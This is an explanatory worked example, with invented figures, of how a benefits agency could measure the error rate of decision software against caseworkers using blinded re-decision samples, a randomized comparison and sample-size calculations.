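Suppose an agency with about 60 caseworkers decides 100,000 housing benefit applications a year and plans to hand the work to software. It knows of 800 wrong decisions from last year, all found through appeals and complaints. The figures are invented, but the calculations would be the same for a real agency.

The agency first defines an error as a decision that is wrong in law, given the facts that a reasonable inquiry would have found. It uses the law as the standard instead of the staff manual because the manual may be wrong. Lawyers from outside the agency check the manual and a few dozen decisions against the legislation.

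For at least six months before the change, the agency logs the following for every case:

- the full file as the caseworker saw it, and the version of the rules in force
- the decision, the reasons for it and the amount of money involved
- whether the caseworker used any software to reach the decision
- every later correction, including informal ones that never became a complaint or appeal

The last item would have helped in Robodebt, where staff apparently settled many disputes without logging a complaint.

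Next comes the re-decision sample. A trial check of 200 files suggests that caseworkers get about 5% of decisions wrong, and the supplier expects its software to get 3% wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of cases needed from each process is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

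If the old process has an error rate of 5% and the software has a rate of 3%, the agency would need about 1,500 cases. If the software's rate were 4%, the agency would need about 6,700. These numbers hardly depend on how many decisions the agency makes in a year.

Two reviewers independently decide each of 1,500 past cases again, without seeing the original decision, and a third settles their disagreements. At an hour per case for each reviewer, this takes 3,000 hours, or nearly two people's work for a year. They find 75 errors, a rate of 5.0% with a 95% range of 4.0% to 6.2%. The caseworkers therefore made between 4,000 and 6,200 errors last year, and the 800 known errors were 13% to 20% of the total.

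The agency then uses the software for 95,000 cases and randomly assigns another 5,000 to caseworkers who don't use it. At an hour per case, those 5,000 would occupy three people full-time, so the agency divides them among ten, who spend the rest of their time on appeals. During the year, reviewers check 1,500 random cases from each group without knowing which process decided them.

| | Caseworkers | Software |
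|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong decisions | 72 | 42 |
| Error rate | 4.8% | 2.8% |

The agency can now claim that this year its software made 42% fewer errors per case than caseworkers did on similar applications. It should also give the 95% range, which is 15% to 60% fewer.

At these rates, the caseworkers made about 240 errors in the 5,000 cases kept with people, and the reviewers found and corrected 72, leaving 168. The software would have made about 140 errors on the same cases. Keeping the human sample therefore gave the agency a current benchmark but led to about 28 extra wrong decisions. The agency could avoid these by reviewing more of the human decisions before they take effect.

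The agency can't claim that the software causes less harm unless it also compares how serious the errors are. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is a wrongful refusal that causes somebody to lose their home. A sample of 1,500 cases has a 22% chance of containing no such refusals. Even if the reviewers found none among the software's decisions, there could have been up to about 190 in the year. The agency should therefore check a larger share of refusals than of approvals, and weight the results so that the extra checks don't distort the overall error rate.

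The claim also applies only to the versions of the software used that year. The agency can test later versions on the 1,500 cases from before the launch, provided the supplier never sees those cases, and check a fresh sample of live decisions each year. Suppose that after three years the benchmark expires and no caseworkers are left who can do the job unaided. If a fresh sample again contains 42 errors in 1,500 cases, the agency can still say with reasonable confidence that the software gets no more than 3.8% of decisions wrong. That would meet a target of 4% set before the launch, but the agency could no longer say that the software is safer than caseworkers would be.
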